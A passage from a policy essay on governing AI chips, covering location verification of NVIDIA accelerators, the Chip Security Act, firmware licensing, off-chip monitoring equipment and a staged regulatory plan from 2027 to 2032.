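The November announcement largely refutes the claim that tracking is infeasible, since NVIDIA now requires customers to use a tracking tool. Researchers had also shown that the method worked on H100s, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reported. It is fairer to object that tracking is untested, because NVIDIA does not appear to have published how often its tool catches a chip that has moved or wrongly flags one that has not. Commerce could ask for a trial in which officials secretly move a few hundred chips and count how many the tool finds.

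NVIDIA also argued in October 2026 that smuggling was tiny compared with the computing power China already had, according to the Argentine news site Infobae. But Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled computing power makes up about a third of China's total. By early December, according to CafeF's headlines, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had acknowledged that some chips had reached China.

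Critics of the bill also compare it to the Clipper chip. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Act, replies that chip companies would hold the location data and would tell officials only about credible evidence of diversion or tampering. Owners of sites with no outside connection could choose audits instead. This is a good answer for American customers, but foreign ones would still have to send readings from their machines to a company subject to American courts. Open-source code at least lets them see what the program sends.

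### Licences in firmware

A location check cannot stop a chip from computing. In 2024 Petrie proposed enforcing licences in firmware, which could start years before a new die was ready. The design needs a chip that runs only signed firmware, rejects older versions and has protected memory that keeps its contents without power. Public documents suggested that the H100 had all three, so Petrie thought existing chips might support licensing within a year.

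Starting with firmware would let a regulator begin licensing several years sooner, because the factory could load it onto every new chip, whatever die was inside. If the world's stock of computing power keeps doubling every nine months, starting three years earlier would leave one-sixteenth as much computing power on chips without licensing. The regulator would also learn how to run a licensing office, including its rules for applicants, signing keys and emergency renewals, on a system that the manufacturer can still patch. The same office could later license chips with security blocks. A laboratory might break the firmware, but smugglers who want to resell a few hundred chips are less likely than a government to have one.

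No chip company appears to have adopted Petrie's scheme, and Petrie moved on in 2025 to the security blocks, which do not depend on one processor. From the start, Foster had wanted the law to require licensing. In 2025, according to Reuters, he planned a bill directing regulators to write rules for tracking chips and for preventing unlicensed ones from starting up. The Chip Security Act kept only the tracking. Foster told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that he would introduce a stricter bill in 2027, requiring advanced processors to have a licence to operate and to verify it before connecting.

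Any bill requiring firmware licensing would have to deal with chips already sold. An owner can keep a chip offline and never update it, so a regulator would have to tie the update to something the owner wants, such as new drivers, repairs, permission to resell or further purchases. Large cloud companies would probably comply but smugglers would not, so firmware licensing would mainly cover chips made after it began.

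Rival governments would also object to rules that NVIDIA could change by signing new firmware. Google, Amazon and AMD would each have to write and sign their own version, and the regulator would have to check every one.

### Equipment added around the chip

Governments that do not trust the chip's maker can put the check outside the chip. Petrie and Aarne's designs include retrofitted versions partly because an international agreement might come before new chips are ready. A network card is a natural place for the check, since servers in a training cluster exchange data through their cards. An enclosure could show whether someone had opened the server to remove the card.

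Installing the equipment would be a large but possible job. At the start of 2027 the world will have about 50 million H100-equivalents. If they were all B300s in 72-GPU racks, they would fill about 200,000 racks, which 800 crews could equip in a working year at one rack per crew per day. The actual work would be several times greater, because older chips are spread over many more machines. The bigger obstacle is that nobody has yet designed and tested a device that rival governments would accept. Owners would also want compensation for the time their machines were switched off.

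Baker and colleagues would rely less on the accelerator. Their RAND paper describes six layers of verification: the chip's own security features, two kinds of separate device attached to the chips, and three methods that depend on people, such as whistleblower programmes. They see a conflict between on-chip checks and commercial chip design. Designers compete on speed, release a new generation about every two years and keep their layouts secret, whereas a check that rivals can trust should be simple, stable and open to inspection. Either side could make a separate device in an older factory that it controls. The device would also work with Huawei's chips, unlike a circuit from NVIDIA or TSMC.

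Equipment outside the chip can record only the data that reaches it. The 72 GPUs in a Blackwell rack exchange data over NVLink, which a tap on the cables between racks would miss. The tap could still help enforce limits on training. Seventy-two B300s working at 35% of their peak speed would perform about 7 × 10²³ operations in 90 days, while the lowest training cap in the treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared is 10²⁴. A developer would need more than four months to exceed that cap on one rack. Any faster run would have to spread to a second rack, and the tap would record the traffic between them. A finished model can often run inside one rack, so taps would reveal much less about how companies use their models.

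Outside equipment is useful only where inspectors can go, and Epoch AI's catalogue of known data centres covers less than half of the world's AI computing power. For an agreement that includes China, outside equipment combined with inspections and whistleblowers is the best choice, because Chinese foundries would not have to adopt a foreign circuit.

### How soon to require the circuit

There is a good case for not legally requiring governance features in the die yet. The die could have a permanent flaw, and a rule written in 2027 would have to describe a circuit that nobody has laid out. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, from rebuilding.tech, instead proposes making chips with security features easier to export. Companies would then compete to build better security features, and officials would not have to choose a design.

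The Bureau of Industry and Security's National Validated End User programme lets approved data centres receive controlled chips more easily. Applicants must be able to verify that the chips have not left the intended country, and the programme explicitly accepts delay-based location checks as a method.

Export incentives only work on companies that want to export, though, and many of the largest fleets of chips are never sold to foreign customers. Google keeps most of its TPUs in its own data centres, so easier exports would give it little reason to add a governance block. The proposal also excludes sales to China and Russia because buyers there might defeat the features, but a tamper-resistant die would be most useful for those sales.

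The cautious argument is therefore mainly about the order of steps. A regulator should pay for a test chip immediately, because missing one chip generation delays the circuit by about two years, but it should not require the circuit until outside teams have attacked it on that chip.

### A staged plan from 2027

This scenario starts in January 2027, with a US regulator and the Chip Security Act in force. It assumes that Congress passes a firmware licensing law during the year, which is optimistic, and that the other governments with advanced foundries, except China, apply the same rules. It also assumes that the world's stock of AI computing power doubles every year, somewhat more slowly than now, and that few chips are retired.

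**In the first year**, the regulator would use measures that already exist:

- It would require location checks on all new exports well before the Act's deadline, and hold a list of chips with the place where each should be.
- It would inspect sites at random, starting in the countries that smugglers use most. A Commerce rule of November 2026 already requires licences for chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*.
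- It would ask the five largest owners, which hold most of the world's AI computing power, for inventories that inspectors could sample.
- It would pay for a test chip with several kinds of security block and hire outside teams to attack it.

By the third year, all accelerators from participating foundries would have been shipping with licensing firmware since January 2028. If an international agreement were in place, crews would be installing monitoring equipment at the largest sites. Designers would need the test chip results by 2028 to include the blocks in chips that tape out at the end of 2029.

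By the sixth year, chips with security blocks would have been on sale for two years. The percentages in this table are shares of the world's computing power at each date, before subtracting chips from foundries that do not take part.

| Date | Chips made by the end of 2027 | Chips made from 2028 to 2030 | Chips made in 2031 and 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 (year 1) | 100%: location checks on new exports, inspections, company inventories | – | – |
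| End of 2029 (year 3) | 25%: the same, with monitoring equipment at large sites | 75%: firmware licences | – |
| End of 2032 (year 6) | 3%: the same | 22%: firmware licences | 75%: security blocks |

If foundries outside the mandate made 3 to 10% of new computing power, the blocks would cover 68 to 73% of the stock of computing power at the end of 2032. If growth in that stock slowed to one doubling every two years from 2030, the blocks would cover less than half, and the firmware would have to protect most of the rest.

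Firmware is also a backup in case the circuit blocks are late. If they missed the 2030 generation and first appeared at the end of 2032, licensing firmware would still be on 97% of the stock, minus the share made by outside foundries. But if Congress did not pass a licensing law, nothing in the plan could stop a diverted chip until the end of 2030.

A flaw in the firmware could expose every chip that depends on it, but the regulator could spread the fix by refusing to renew licences for chips that had not installed it. That would work unless the flaw let owners run their chips without a licence, in which case the regulator would have to go back to inspecting the affected chips.

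The plan would never cover the chips that smugglers had already moved to China, or those that disappeared in 2027 before licensing began. A single owner with enough of them could still do large training runs.

The other weak spot is chips inside the United States. The Chip Security Act covers exports, and BISI notes that Chinese companies operating in the United States may buy advanced chips there without an export licence. The November rule also caps the computing power that Chinese companies can rent, but ChinaTalk's guests warned that a rule that stops at the US border could move rentals from Malaysia to the Washington suburbs. Foster's licensing bill could close that gap if it covered every advanced chip, wherever it was. If it covered only exports, a Chinese company could rent governed chips with valid licences in Virginia, and the circuit on the die would detect no violation.
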